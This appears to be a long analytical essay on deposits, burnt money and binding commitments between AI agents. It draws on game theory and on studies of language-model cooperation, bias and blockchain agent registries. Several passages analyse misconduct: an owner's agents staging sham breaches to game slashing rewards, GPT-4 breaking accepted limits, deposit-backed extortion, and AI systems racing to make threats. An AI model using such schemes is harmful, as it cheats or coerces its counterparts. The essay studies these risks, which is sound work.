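If one principal owns both players in the prisoner's dilemma, it cares about their total payoff, which is 6 if both cooperate, 5 if one defects and 2 if both defect. It has no commitment problem, so any deposit the two agents post with each other must be meant to influence someone else. A promise to pay compensation costs the principal nothing, since it would be paying itself. The two agents could stage a long series of deals, including a few breaches followed by prompt compensation, to impress future partners.

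Destroying a forfeited deposit makes the loss real, unless part of it goes to whoever reports the breach. Suppose the deposit is 2.86 and the reporter receives 1. A cheats a stranger and gains 2. Before the stranger can complain, another agent with the same principal reports a breach in a sham deal covered by the same deposit. The principal gets 1 back, so it loses only 1.86 of the deposit, which is less than the 2 it gained. Hu and Rong warn about orchestrated slashing of this kind and recommend penalties based on objective, reproducible faults. Such penalties would not stop the trick if the sham breach were provable. The contract could instead reserve a separate deposit for each deal, or wait for all complaints before paying anyone.

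### Whether burnt money could bind through a bias

If an agent ignores what it has already spent, burning money leaves its temptation to defect at 2. People often don't ignore past spending, and keep putting money into a failing project because they have already put so much in. Economists call this the sunk cost fallacy, and a related term is escalation of commitment. If language models did the same, an agent that had burnt money to support a promise might keep the promise so that the money wasn't wasted.

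Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, tested OpenAI's o4-mini in 6,500 trials based on a classic experiment about business investment. In the first study, the model played an executive who had put $10 million into one of two divisions and later had $20 million more to divide between them. The model gave the chosen division an average of $4.65 million if it had done badly and $14.41 million if it had done well. It gave a failing division slightly more, $5.18 million, if a predecessor had made the first investment. In the original experiment, people put the most money into a failing division they had chosen themselves. As an adviser, the model never supported a plan to reinvest in a division that had done badly.

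The results were very different when two copies of the model discussed the decision. They escalated in 99.2% of cases when they were equal partners, and in 46.2% when one decided and the other only advised. In a final study, the model played an executive who had championed a failing division for two decades, was getting divorced and had a child's college tuition to pay. It put an average of 68.95% of the new money into that division. But the executive's stock options were also tied to the division, so the model may have been responding to the character's future interests as well as the character's past.

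Most later tests that isolate past spending have found little or no effect. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) described a project with poor prospects to the open-weight model gpt-oss-120B, with or without a sentence about earlier investment. The sentence made no difference under any of the labels, settings or personas tried, whereas in people the effect is about 35 percentage points. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026), the model Jev never chose to invest in 2,000 responses, but earlier spending raised the average probability it gave to investing by about 5 to 9 percentage points, which could change a close decision.

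Some evidence conflicts with this. *CogBias* (2026) cites 2024 work by Malberg and colleagues in which models recommended continuing failing projects when sunk costs were mentioned. Differences in wording may explain part of the disagreement. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), for example, measured escalation by attributing a past decision either to the model or to someone else, which tests a model's attachment to its own decisions more than to money already spent.

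A partner should not rely on this bias to make an agent keep a promise after burning money. Even if a model had the bias, the operator could start a new session with no record of the burn. The tests also concern failing investments, where spending more continues the same project. None of them measured whether a model that has paid to support a promise is more likely to keep it.

### How models respond to stated costs

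A deposit requires less of a model than a burn does, because it works through a future loss and the model only has to take that stated cost into account. Arbel and colleagues think today's agents already do this, since agents change their plans when a tool is slow or unavailable. They have also built an interactive simulation in which readers can watch models respond to changing legal penalties.

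Experiments on simpler costs are less encouraging. Ye and Tan cite earlier research in which language models often exceeded a stated token budget when it was tight. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) studied agents, mostly built on small models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, that kept querying a failing source of information. Telling them the cost of each query, or the rule for when to stop, was not enough to make them stop in response to the evidence. Every model did better when software enforced the rule than it did by itself.

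These costs were tokens and queries, and larger models may handle them better. But the results suggest that telling an agent about a deposit does not guarantee that λ is close to 1. A principal with a lot at stake could have separate software block any action that would forfeit the deposit. The agent's attitude to the loss would then matter much less, if the software could recognize a breach in advance.

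### Proposals and working systems

An AI agent could also pledge computing power instead of money. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (Baxi, 2026) proposes "compute bonds", in which an agent deposits hours on specialized chips or prepaid use of a model, and forfeits them if it breaks a contract or fails a safety audit. If the agent buys its own computing power, the forfeit would directly reduce its ability to act. An ordinary principal would lose something much like money if it could have sold the credits, but nothing if it could not have used them anyway. Baxi leaves the detailed design to future work. The wider proposal also caps the total penalties an agent can owe on its open contracts, with a higher cap for agents that do better in audits.

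*A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (2026) proposes using a worker's pay as the deposit. People would rent out idle computers to run AI models, and the network would hold their earnings while it made unpredictable checks, so newcomers would not need savings to join. The usual conditions on the deposit's size and the judge's accuracy would still apply. *AgentCity* (2026) specifies a contract that records a separate locked stake for each agent and task, which would prevent an agent from pledging the same money twice within that system.

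The most widely adopted standard, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, has three registries. The identity registry gives each agent a permanent entry on the ledger, the reputation registry collects feedback from clients, and the validation registry records independent checks of an agent's work. In one kind of check, validators stake their own money and repeat the job. The stake gives validators a reason to be honest but doesn't commit the agent to anything. The standard leaves the rules for rewards and slashing to whoever builds the checking service.

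In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every identity and reputation record on three blockchains from the standard's launch in January 2026 to May 13.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a working service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Median cost of faking or ruining a reputation | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
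| Reviewers flagged as coordinated fakes | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no valid feedback once those reviews are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

The standard forbids owners from reviewing their own agents, but an owner can do so by opening another wallet. A reputation that costs five cents to fake is also a very weak deposit, since a cheat who ruins it loses only five cents. Entries can be sold, so an agent's good record may have been earned under a previous owner.

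Xiong and colleagues found no working copy of the validation registry on any of the three main networks, so more than 170,000 agents had registered without the part of the standard that would put money at stake. Some developers are building that part themselves. In the forum discussion *ERC-8004*, one describes a registry of "watchtowers" that must post a stake to join, wait before withdrawing it, and can have it slashed. Ethereum's own validators also have deposits at stake, but they follow fixed rules on behalf of their operators and do not negotiate deals.

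Hu and Rong compare stake with several other grounds for trust, including reputation and proof. Stake works only if an agent cares about losing its collateral, so it fails against an attacker willing to accept that loss to do damage. An attacker can also spread its risk over many identities, collude with the judges, or behave well in small deals before cheating in a large one. Reputation has similar weaknesses and takes time to build. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) adds that an agent can inflate its record by accepting only easy tasks. Proof, such as a signed record or an attested program, works even if the agent doesn't mind losing money. It can show that an agent followed a rule, but not that the rule was a good one, and many tasks are too vague or costly to verify this way.

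Hu and Rong's comparison rests on argument rather than experiments. They recommend combining the methods based on what could go wrong. An agent answering public questions would need no deposit, and one making small, reversible payments would post a small refundable bond. For high-stakes actions, they want proof of each step and a stake or insurance that covers the worst likely loss. Where lives are at risk, they would add human approval and hard limits that the agent cannot override.

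## When costly commitment helps agents cooperate

A deposit can leave its owner worse off, even if the owner values it highly, because it restrains only the owner. Suppose A alone posts a deposit of 3 before a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, and a contract destroys it if A defects. A then has a reason to cooperate, but B can still gain at A's expense by defecting.

| Only A has posted a deposit | B cooperates | B defects |
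|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 2, 0 | −2, 1 |

With the deposit, A does better by cooperating whatever B does. B can see this, so it defects and gets 5, while A gets 0. Without the deposit, both would have defected and A would have gotten 1.

### Deposits that depend on each other

Suppose two agents each decide whether to post a deposit without knowing what the other will do. An agent that posts one will then cooperate, and an agent that doesn't will defect.

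| | B posts a deposit | B posts nothing |
|---|---|---|
| A posts a deposit | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A posts nothing | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is the prisoner's dilemma again. Neither agent posts a deposit, for the same reason that neither would have cooperated without one.

A contract can solve this by taking effect only when both deposits have arrived and refunding any deposit that arrives alone. An agent that posts a deposit then gets 3 if the other agent also posts and 1 if it doesn't. An agent that refuses gets 1 either way, so posting can no longer leave an agent worse off than refusing.

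Alternatively, the contract could return A's deposit if B defects, so that A wants to do whatever B does. This works if B moves first and A can see the move. If the two move at the same time, B still gains by defecting, and both end up with 1.

If both agents post returnable deposits and move at the same time, mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, because an agent that expects the other to defect can defect too without losing anything. If agents instead forfeit their deposits for any defection, mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium.

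Promises to pay for cooperation have a similar weakness. Suppose both agents have promised to pay 2.1 for the other's cooperation, which leaves each with 3. A could change its promise so that it pays 2.1 if it also cooperates but only 1.1 if it defects. B would still cooperate, because 1.1 is better than the 1 it would get from mutual defection. A would then defect and keep 5 − 1.1 = 3.9. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) cites a 2005 proof by the economists Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie that payments each player promises on its own do not achieve cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Some later designs therefore require every player to accept a contract before it takes effect.

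### Whether cooperation is worth its price

Two agents that move from mutual defection to mutual cooperation get 6 between them instead of 2, a gain of 4. Any resources the commitment uses up come out of this gain. With a judge that catches 80% of cheats and wrongly convicts 10% of honest agents, the deposit formula requires each agent to post 2.86. Two honest agents then lose an average of 0.57 between them through wrong verdicts. Locking the money up for a month costs them only about 0.01, which the table omits.

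| Arrangement between two honest agents | Gain from cooperation | Used up | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| One round, with forfeited deposits burnt | 4 | 0.57 | 3.43 |
| One round, with forfeited deposits paid to the partner | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Five rounds, each agent burning just over 4 first | 20 | 8 | 12 |
| Five rounds, each agent burning 6 first | 20 | 12 | 8 |

In the five-round example, burning uses up at least 40% of the gain, even though every agent in the table is honest. Paying forfeits to the partner destroys nothing, but it gives the partner a reason to make false accusations.

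The table also assumes that nobody would have cooperated without the commitment. Suppose six pairs in seven would have cooperated anyway. Requiring burnt deposits from everyone would then gain 4 from the seventh pair and lose 0.57 from each of the seven, for a net benefit of zero. A marketplace should therefore find out how often its agents cooperate without deposits before requiring them.

### Why very high penalties can fail

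In the prisoner's dilemma, a deposit that is larger than necessary does no harm if the judge never convicts an honest agent. The result is different when agents promise a particular amount of effort and then choose how much to make. *Promises and Endogenous Reneging Costs* (Heller and Sturrock, 2018) models two partners who each promise a level of effort from 0 to 1, hear the other's promise, and then choose their actual effort. Each partner earns the product of the two efforts, minus *c*/2 times the square of its own effort. Breaking a promise costs λ/2 times the square of the gap between promised and actual effort, where λ now stands for the strength of the penalty. Heller and Sturrock meant this as a psychological cost, but a fine would have the same effect on the partners' choices.

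Suppose *c* is 1.1. If both partners made the maximum effort, each would earn 0.45. Without a penalty, a partner does best by working about 9% less than the other (1/1.1 times as hard). Since each wants to do less than the other, both end up doing nothing. The table applies Heller and Sturrock's equations to penalties of different strengths, and the last column subtracts the penalty.

| Strength of the penalty (λ) | Effort promised | Effort made | Each partner's payoff |
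|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.41 |
| 7.7 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.44 |
| 8 or more | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The partnership does better as the penalty rises to about 7.8, but collapses beyond that. When the penalty is extremely high, both partners do almost exactly what they promised, so choosing a promise is the same as choosing an effort. Each partner wants to promise about 9% less than the other, so the promises shrink to zero. With a moderate penalty, partners can still adjust their effort somewhat after hearing each other's promises. A higher promise from A then leads B to work harder, which makes it worthwhile for A to promise the maximum.

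The useful range narrows as effort becomes more burdensome. It runs from about 0.03 to 7.8 when *c* is 1.1 and from 0.18 to 2.4 when *c* is 1.2. Once *c* reaches 1.25, no penalty that applies equally to both partners can make the partnership work.

Heller and Sturrock point out that the collapse depends on the partners making their promises simultaneously and paying a penalty for doing more than they promised as well as for doing less. When Heller and Sturrock relaxed these assumptions, high penalties could support some effort, though less than moderate penalties did. The promises in the model also cannot depend on each other. If a contract took effect only when both agents had promised the maximum, a partner that promised 9% less would void it, so a high penalty would be safe.

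They also found that if more successful types spread through a population, everyone ends up with the highest penalty that still works. This requires that each partner can usually see how much the other would suffer for breaking a promise. AI agents often can't see this, because a deposit's size does not reveal how much its owner cares about losing it.

### Gifts that show an intention to stay

In a single prisoner's dilemma, burning money can't separate honest agents from exploiters, because exploiters gain more from being trusted. But in some partnerships, a disloyal agent gains nothing from being trusted. *Evolution of conditional and unconditional commitment* (Quillien, 2020) studies a game in which two agents can each stay in a joint project or leave with a sure payoff *w*. An agent that stays while the other leaves gets nothing. If both stay, each receives the project's value to it,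 a number drawn uniformly from 0 to 1 that the other agent can't see.

This partnership can fail simply because each agent doubts that the other will stay. Suppose *w* is 0.3. An agent that values the project at less than 0.3 will leave, so its partner can expect it to stay at most 70% of the time. Staying is then worthwhile only for agents that value the project above 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. But that lowers the chance of staying to 57%, which raises the threshold to 0.53, and so on until nobody stays. Quillien shows that this happens whenever *w* is above 1/4.

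Now suppose each agent can first send a gift that costs it *g*. An agent that intends to leave will get *w* whatever its partner does, so only agents that might stay have a reason to give. Quillien found two stable conventions. When *w* is below 1 − 2√*g*, a gift can mean "I will stay if you also sent one." When *w* is below (1 − *g*)/2, it can mean "I will stay whatever you do." With a gift that costs 0.05, these limits are about 0.55 and 0.48, roughly double the limit without gifts.

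If *w* is 0.3 and agents follow the first convention, those that value the project above 0.38 send a gift, and both agents stay in about 38% of meetings. Their average payoff after subtracting the gifts is 0.42, compared with 0.3 if everyone walks away. This average leaves out any benefit to the recipient. Quillien's conditions don't depend on that benefit either, so agents could burn the 0.05 instead of giving it away.

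In Quillien's simulations, free signals helped agents that had always walked away to start cooperating when *w* was low. When *w* was above 1/4, cooperation fell much faster with free signals than with a gift costing 0.05. Agents that intend to leave lose nothing by sending a free signal, so the signal gradually stops being informative. The agents in these simulations spend their own payoff and nobody enforces their promises, so this model is the closest here to pure burning. But the agents follow simple inherited rules and do not reason as language models do.

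### Paying to arrange an agreement

Agents can also spend resources on the agreement itself, for example by negotiating it or running a smart contract. *Good Agreements Make Good Friends* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2013) models this in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma where cooperating costs 1 and gives the other player 2. Some players propose an agreement before playing and pay a fee to set it up. If the other player accepts and then defects, it has to compensate the proposer. If it refuses the agreement, they don't play and both get 0.

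The main threat comes from free-riders, who cooperate when someone else proposes an agreement but never propose one themselves. When two proposers meet, each pays the fee half the time, so with a fee of *F* they average 1 − *F*/2. A proposer who meets a free-rider gets 1 − *F*, and the free-rider gets 1. Two free-riders who meet both defect and get 0. If the two types are equally common, proposers do better when

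(1 − *F*/2) + (1 − *F*) > 1 + 0,

which means that *F* is below 2/3. If proposers insist on sharing the fee, and won't play with anyone who refuses, the limit rises to 2.

The same kind of calculation shows that compensation must exceed 1 + 3*F*/4 to deter players who accept an agreement and then defect. Han and colleagues simulated populations of 100 players who tended to copy whoever was doing well, with compensation set at 4. When the fee was small, the population consisted of proposers most of the time. Raising the compensation beyond a certain level made little difference. Punishing defectors without a prior agreement required a much harsher penalty, about 14, to reach the same level of cooperation.

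Free-riders can sometimes help agents cooperate. According to *When agreement-accepting free-riders are a necessary evil for the evolution of cooperation*, proposers who cannot tell in advance who will accept an agreement can isolate defectors in the one-shot game only by allying with free-riders who accept agreements but never propose them.

The proposers in these models burn the fee, but cooperation depends mostly on enforcement. *Institutional Incentives for the Evolution of Committed Cooperation* (2021) notes that such models assume an institution that makes players who break an agreement compensate their partners. *Words are not Wind* (2023) relies on public commitments and reputation instead. In its simulations, cooperation evolved wherever the benefit exceeded the combined cost of cooperating and arranging the commitment. This approach would suit agents with lasting identities, but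 not those that can escape a bad reputation by switching identities for a few cents.

### Contracts between language models

Tewolde and colleagues compared several ways of getting language models to cooperate in four games, including a prisoner's dilemma. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one of which reasoned before answering. They told each model to maximize its own points. These are the average results, where 0% is what players get if everyone defects and 100% is what they get if everyone cooperates.

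| Arrangement | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| Changing partners, with detailed records of past play | 23% |
| Changing partners, with simpler records | 32% |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% |
| A mediator that can play on the models' behalf | 70% |
| Contracts | 80% |

In the contract version, each model proposed a set of payments that depended on what the players did. The models voted on the proposals, and the winning contract took effect only if every player accepted it. In the prisoner's dilemma, 81% of the proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the other player did, and sometimes better. A bad proposal often did no harm, because the players needed only one good proposal.

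Results differed widely between models. GPT-4o did poorly with contracts, and Claude sometimes cooperated with players that took advantage of it. Tewolde and colleagues also simulated what would happen if users gradually switched to the models that scored best. Cooperation rose to nearly 100% under contracts and fell to 2% without any arrangement.

The contracts in this experiment moved points from one player to another after the game, and the software always made these transfers. No model burnt or deposited anything. The results therefore show that models can write and accept useful terms when enforcement is perfect and free.

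Wyse and colleagues tested contracts in their board game, a longer task in which players need each other's chips. Six models each played against a copy of themselves on 80 boards. Without contracts, players broke 32% of their promises to pay for a partner's move. The rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B. Pairs earned 77% of the highest possible joint score without contracts, and 89% when they could agree on a contract that software then carried out.

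The form of the contract made a large difference on boards where neither player could finish alone. Both players reached the goal in 61% of games without a contract, 79% with a contract written as code, and 46% when a language model instead interpreted a record of the negotiation. Players with these looser contracts proposed about half as many additional trades as those with coded ones, often because they thought the contract already covered what they needed.

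On boards where only one player needed help, coded contracts raised the weaker player's average score by 68% but made no significant difference to the stronger player's. A stronger agent would therefore have little reason to pay for such a contract, though it might if it could negotiate a better share.

Players in this game also set nothing aside in advance. The software transferred promised chips automatically, so a player who scored 0 for failing to deliver a pledged chip did so because it lacked the chip, not because it chose to cheat. Wyse and colleagues left penalties for defection and the cost of forming a contract to future work. They ran most models only once per board.

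An earlier project, Flashbots' *Efficacy of Commitment Devices (CDs) in Multi-Agent Games*, gave Claude 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a fixed set of contracts in a prisoner's dilemma, a game about contributing to a shared pot, and a game about harvesting apples without exhausting the supply. Flashbots, which researches blockchain markets, reports much more cooperation in the simpler games and mixed results in more complicated ones, but gives no figures. GPT-4 sometimes accepted limits on harvesting while surrounded by apples, then harvested them anyway and paid the penalty. This suggests that an agent may accept a commitment without working out whether it will want to keep it. The contracts enforced these penalties, and the models staked nothing beforehand.

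### Locking money in a bank run

Commitment can also help agents that would all prefer to cooperate but fear that others won't. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) simulates a bank run with language models. Each of 15 depositors had about 1 unit in a bank. Those who stayed to the end would receive 1.114 per unit if the bank survived, while those who withdrew received 1. The bank held little cash, so it had to meet withdrawals by selling its investments at a loss, and enough withdrawals would ruin it.

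Fu and colleagues also simulated a borrower whose eight lenders could demand repayment or wait, and a crowdfunding campaign that needed 14 of its 15 backers to pledge. They tested seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, five times each under each set of rules. When the models had no way to commit, 77% of the bank runs, 83% of the loans and 23% of the campaigns ended in failure.

They then tried three kinds of commitment. The bank could pay depositors who promised to stay, ask depositors to promise without payment, or leave them to form their own coalition. The lenders and backers had equivalent options. The table gives the average welfare, where 0 is the worst possible outcome and 1 is the best.

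| | Bank run | Loan | Crowdfunding |
|---|---|---|---|
| No commitment | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.79 |
| Paid promises | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.82 |
| Unpaid promises | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| Coalition | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.92 |

Paying depositors to commit was never the best method. The payments added to what the bank owed, so it made fewer offers and fewer depositors committed. Success seemed to depend on getting many participants to commit early. When more than 45% of the money was committed in the first three rounds, 82% of trials succeeded, compared with 37% when 10% or less was committed. Uncommitted depositors were also less likely to withdraw when they could see that others had committed.

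The models differed greatly here too. With Claude Sonnet 5, which had lost every trial when there was no way to commit, coalitions saved the bank in all five trials. They saved it in only one trial with GPT-5.6 Sol and in none with GPT-5.6 Terra.

These agents did risk something of their own, because a depositor who committed could not withdraw even if the bank began to fail. The software made it impossible to break the commitment while it lasted, so their money was not a bond they could forfeit by breaking it. Agents in the unpaid schemes could leave after giving notice, which suggests that even a short commitment can help when everyone wants the same outcome. The commitments also gave agents more up-to-date information, and Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot separate the effect of this information from that of the contract terms.

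### How much free talk achieves

Information can change play without any commitment. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, had pairs of small language models play four games for ten rounds each. The games included the prisoner's dilemma and chicken, with the same payoffs as in the tables at the start. In half of the matches, each player could send a free, non-binding sentence before every round.

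The models changed their action from one round to the next 63.8% of the time without messages, but only 18.9% of the time with them. With messages, they also cooperated more and gained between 0.4 and 1.0 points per round, depending on the game. The models risked nothing, and nobody enforced what they said.

Much of this improvement came from correcting very erratic play. Without messages, Qwen 2.5 7B switched actions after every round in 91.5% of its games. It did this even in a game where cooperating was always the better choice, so a lack of trust cannot fully explain the switching. In a follow-up test that replayed earlier games, messages from the partner made Qwen's choices steadier by 12.9 percentage points, but irrelevant text also made them steadier, by 7.4 points. For Falcon 3 7B, irrelevant text worked about as well as a real message.

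The four models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters, and more capable models may respond differently. In the experiments of Tewolde and colleagues, most models defected consistently in one-shot games and explained their choices in terms of their own payoff. A model that reasons this way has little reason to believe a promise in a prisoner's dilemma when the other player gives up nothing to make it. Even so, the result suggests that when a contract gives models a chance to talk, some of the improvement in the contract experiments may come from talking. Talk is unlikely to explain all of the improvement in the board game, since players who negotiated loosely worded contracts did worse than players with no contract.

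None of the studies reported here separates the effect of burning resources from the effect of enforcement. The evolutionary models that include pure waste do not use language models, and the experiments with language models either enforce the terms or cost the agents nothing. An experiment could separate the two effects by having models play a single prisoner's dilemma after both send a free message, both burn 3 units, or both deposit 3 units under a contract that seizes a player's deposit if they defect. If burning produced more cooperation than free messages, the difference would come from the sacrifice, and any further increase with deposits would come from enforcement. Agents that care only about their payoffs should defect after either a burn or a free message.

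## When costly commitment makes threats work

If only one agent posts a deposit in the prisoner's dilemma, its partner has a reason to defect, but in chicken the agent that posts the deposit wins. For example, A could deposit 2 in a game of chicken under a contract that destroys the money if A yields.

| Only A has posted a deposit | B yields | B stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| A yields | 1, 3 | −1, 5 |
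| A stands firm | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

A now does better by standing firm whatever B does. B can see this, so it yields and gets 1 instead of 0, while A gets 5 and its deposit back. Any deposit above 1 has this effect. The deposit helps A here because B's best response to an opponent that will stand firm is to yield.

### Extortion backed by a deposit

A deposit can also support a demand for something the agent has no claim to. Suppose a threatener demands 3 from a target and threatens to cause 4 in damage if the target refuses. Causing the damage would cost the threatener 1.

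| | Threatener's payoff | Target's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The target pays | 3 | −3 |
| The target refuses and the threatener does the damage | −1 | −4 |
| The target refuses and the threatener backs down | 0 | 0 |
| The same, after the threatener has deposited 2 | −2 | 0 |

Without a deposit, the threatener would rather back down than spend 1 on pointless damage, so the target can safely refuse. Suppose the threatener deposits 2 under a contract that destroys the money if the target refuses and the threatener does not do the damage. Backing down would then cost 2, more than the 1 it costs to do the damage, so the threat is credible. The target pays 3 to avoid losing 4. Again, any deposit above 1 is enough.

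Once the target pays, the threatener gets its deposit back without having to do the damage. It keeps nearly all of the 3 and can use the same deposit against someone else. An honest agent also gets its deposit back, but it must first spend resources to keep its promise, so successful cooperation uses more resources than successful coercion.

A threatener that uses one deposit to back threats against many targets risks having several refuse together. Suppose it pledges 2.5 against ten targets and forfeits all of it if it spares even one that refuses. If one target refuses, the threatener spends 1 on the damage to save its deposit. If three refuse, the damage would cost 3, so it does better to give up the 2.5 and leave them all alone. But a target that refuses alone loses 4, so each has to trust the others to refuse too.

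Burning 2 in advance would not make the threat credible. It could only suggest that the threatener has some other reason to follow through, as when the defender in Sawada and colleagues' model reveals its resolve.

### When both sides can commit

B can post a deposit too. Suppose each player in a game of chicken decides whether to commit without seeing the other's choice, and both yield if neither commits.

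| | B commits | B does not commit |
|---|---|---|
| A commits | 0, 0 | 5, 1 |
| A does not commit | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

Choosing whether to commit is itself a game of chicken, played before the original one. If B commits with probability *p*, A gets 5(1 − *p*) on average by committing and *p* + 3(1 − *p*) by not committing. These are equal when *p* is 2/3. If both players commit with that probability, both are committed 4/9 of the time and each averages 5/3, as in ordinary chicken.

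The assumption that uncommitted players both yield is optimistic, since either could gain by standing firm. If players who don't commit instead play the mixed-strategy equilibrium of ordinary chicken, each player commits with probability 10/13 and averages about 1.15, less than the 5/3 they would average if neither could commit.

Commitments in practice are often less reliable than this. The economist Vincent Crawford modeled bargainers who try to commit to a demand and only later learn how much they would lose by backing down. According to *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011), Crawford showed in 1982 that such bargainers can fail to agree. When they are unlikely to lose much by backing down, every equilibrium involves some risk of disagreement.

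Chicken shows why weak commitments guarantee a risk of disagreement. Suppose an attempt to commit holds with probability *q* and otherwise has no effect. If A's attempt holds, A gets 5 instead of 3 when B's attempt has failed, and 0 instead of 1 when B's has held. Trying is therefore worthwhile if 2(1 − *q*) is more than *q*, or *q* is below 2/3. Both players try when commitments are this weak, so sometimes both attempts hold.

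| Chance that an attempt holds (*q*) | Chance of a collision | Each player's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 2.97 |
| 0.3 | 9% | 2.73 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 2.25 |
| 2/3 | 44% | 1.67 |

Attempts at commitment do little damage when they rarely hold. Tatur proved a similar result for bargaining in general in *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments*: as both sides' power to commit shrinks to nothing, the outcome approaches the generalized Nash bargaining solution, a standard formula for a compromise. Dutta (2024) found in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* that bargainers who are familiar with each other agree immediately, but AI agents that meet only once will often be strangers.

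### Commitment races

If whoever commits first wins, agents have a reason to hurry. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) applies this to AI systems that choose actions only by their expected consequences. Such a system will threaten anyone likely to give in, and will itself give in to any credible threat unless its reputation is at stake. All of these systems would benefit from learning more before they committed, but each does better by committing early. An agent counts as first if the other learns of its commitment before making its own, regardless of clock time.

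Even agents that only want to protect themselves from bullies can end up in conflict. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each commit to punishing anyone who demands more than a fair share, but define fairness differently. Suppose agents A and B have to divide 12 hours of computing time, of which B can use at most 6. The Nash bargaining solution maximizes the product of their gains, so each gets 6 hours. Another standard formula, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, gives each agent the same fraction of the most it could have had, so A gets 8 hours and B gets 4. If A has committed to the second formula and B to the first, they demand 14 hours in total, and each regards the other as a bully.

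People also fail to agree when they can choose between standards of fairness. *Behavioural Economics*, a set of lecture slides by Crawford (2013), summarizes experiments that Alvin Roth and his collaborators ran in the 1970s and 1980s. Two people had to agree on how to divide 100 lottery tickets. Each ticket gave its holder a 1% chance of winning a prize, typically $5 for one person and $20 for the other. They could split the tickets equally or give 80 to the person with the smaller prize, which would make their expected winnings equal. Between 8% and 33% of pairs reached no agreement and got nothing. Disagreement was most common when both people knew enough to apply more than one standard of fairness, or when it was not public who knew what.

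Kokotajlo expects AI systems to be more prone to such races than people, because they can bind themselves by changing their own code and may care less about their reputation. He is not certain the problem is big, and an AI system might also see the danger and wait.

Waiting to see the other agent's commitment is also risky. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes agents that can learn about each other's commitments before making their own, or deliberately prevent themselves from learning. Suppose B looks at A's program before choosing its own. B will then yield to whatever it finds, so A has reason to write a program that stands firm against anyone who looked, which leaves B with 1. If B commits to stand firm without looking, it gets 5 if A's program yields and 0 if it doesn't, which is better on average if A yields more than one time in five. Both agents may reason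 this way, in which case neither yields.

DiGiovanni does not assume that the agents reach a Nash equilibrium, in which each correctly anticipates the other's choice, because agents that avoid information about each other could easily guess wrong. Agents could also commit in stages, for instance by first binding a successor to a general way of making decisions and settling its exact demands later.

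### Tying hands or spending more

Burning money seems safer than making a binding commitment because the agent can still back down. In Fearon's model of crises between states, sinking costs does carry a lower risk of war, but leaders do better on average by tying their hands. Leaders who tie their hands lose nothing if the threat works, whereas money spent up front is gone either way. In equilibrium, leaders never bluff with either method, so those who have spent money or tied their hands always respond if the other side challenges them. The extra risk of war from tying hands comes from leaders who would otherwise have given way.

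An agent could accept a large risk of this kind. Suppose A posts a deposit in a game of chicken, but one opponent in ten never yields. A still averages a payoff of 4.5, with a 10% chance of a collision. If A would otherwise have to yield and get 1, the deposit is worth posting unless more than four in five opponents refuse to yield.

Sunk costs can also escalate if both sides keep spending. Suppose two agents that want the same delivery slot take turns either to yield or to burn 1 and stay in the contest. The agent that yields gets 1 and the other gets 5, each minus what it has burnt. In one equilibrium, each agent yields with probability 1/4 on each of its turns. Burning 1 then gives an agent a 1/4 chance of getting 5 instead of 1, an expected gain equal to the amount burnt, so it does equally well on average by burning or yielding.

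The outcome is worth 6 to the agents together, and they burn 3 on average before one yields. The agent that moves first ends up with 1 on average, no more than if it had yielded immediately. In about 13% of contests, the agents burn more than 6. They keep going because burning more always looks as reasonable as it did the last time.

The contest ends differently if the agents know each other's budgets. Suppose B can afford two payments and A can afford more. Once B's money runs out, A can win by paying once more, so B would waste its payments and should yield at the start. The richer agent wins without burning anything, as long as it can prove that it is richer. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give strikes, lawsuits and wars as examples of bargaining failures, and raise the question of when attempts to win a larger share waste part of what there is to divide.

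Some spending also makes a conflict less bad for the spender. Slantchev (2004), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises and the Price of Peace*, notes that mobilizing an army both sinks costs and ties hands, because the army costs money whatever happens and also improves the chance of winning a war. In his model, a state that cares little about the dispute does not mobilize, and one that cares a great deal mobilizes enough to make its opponent give up. States in between mobilize and then attack.

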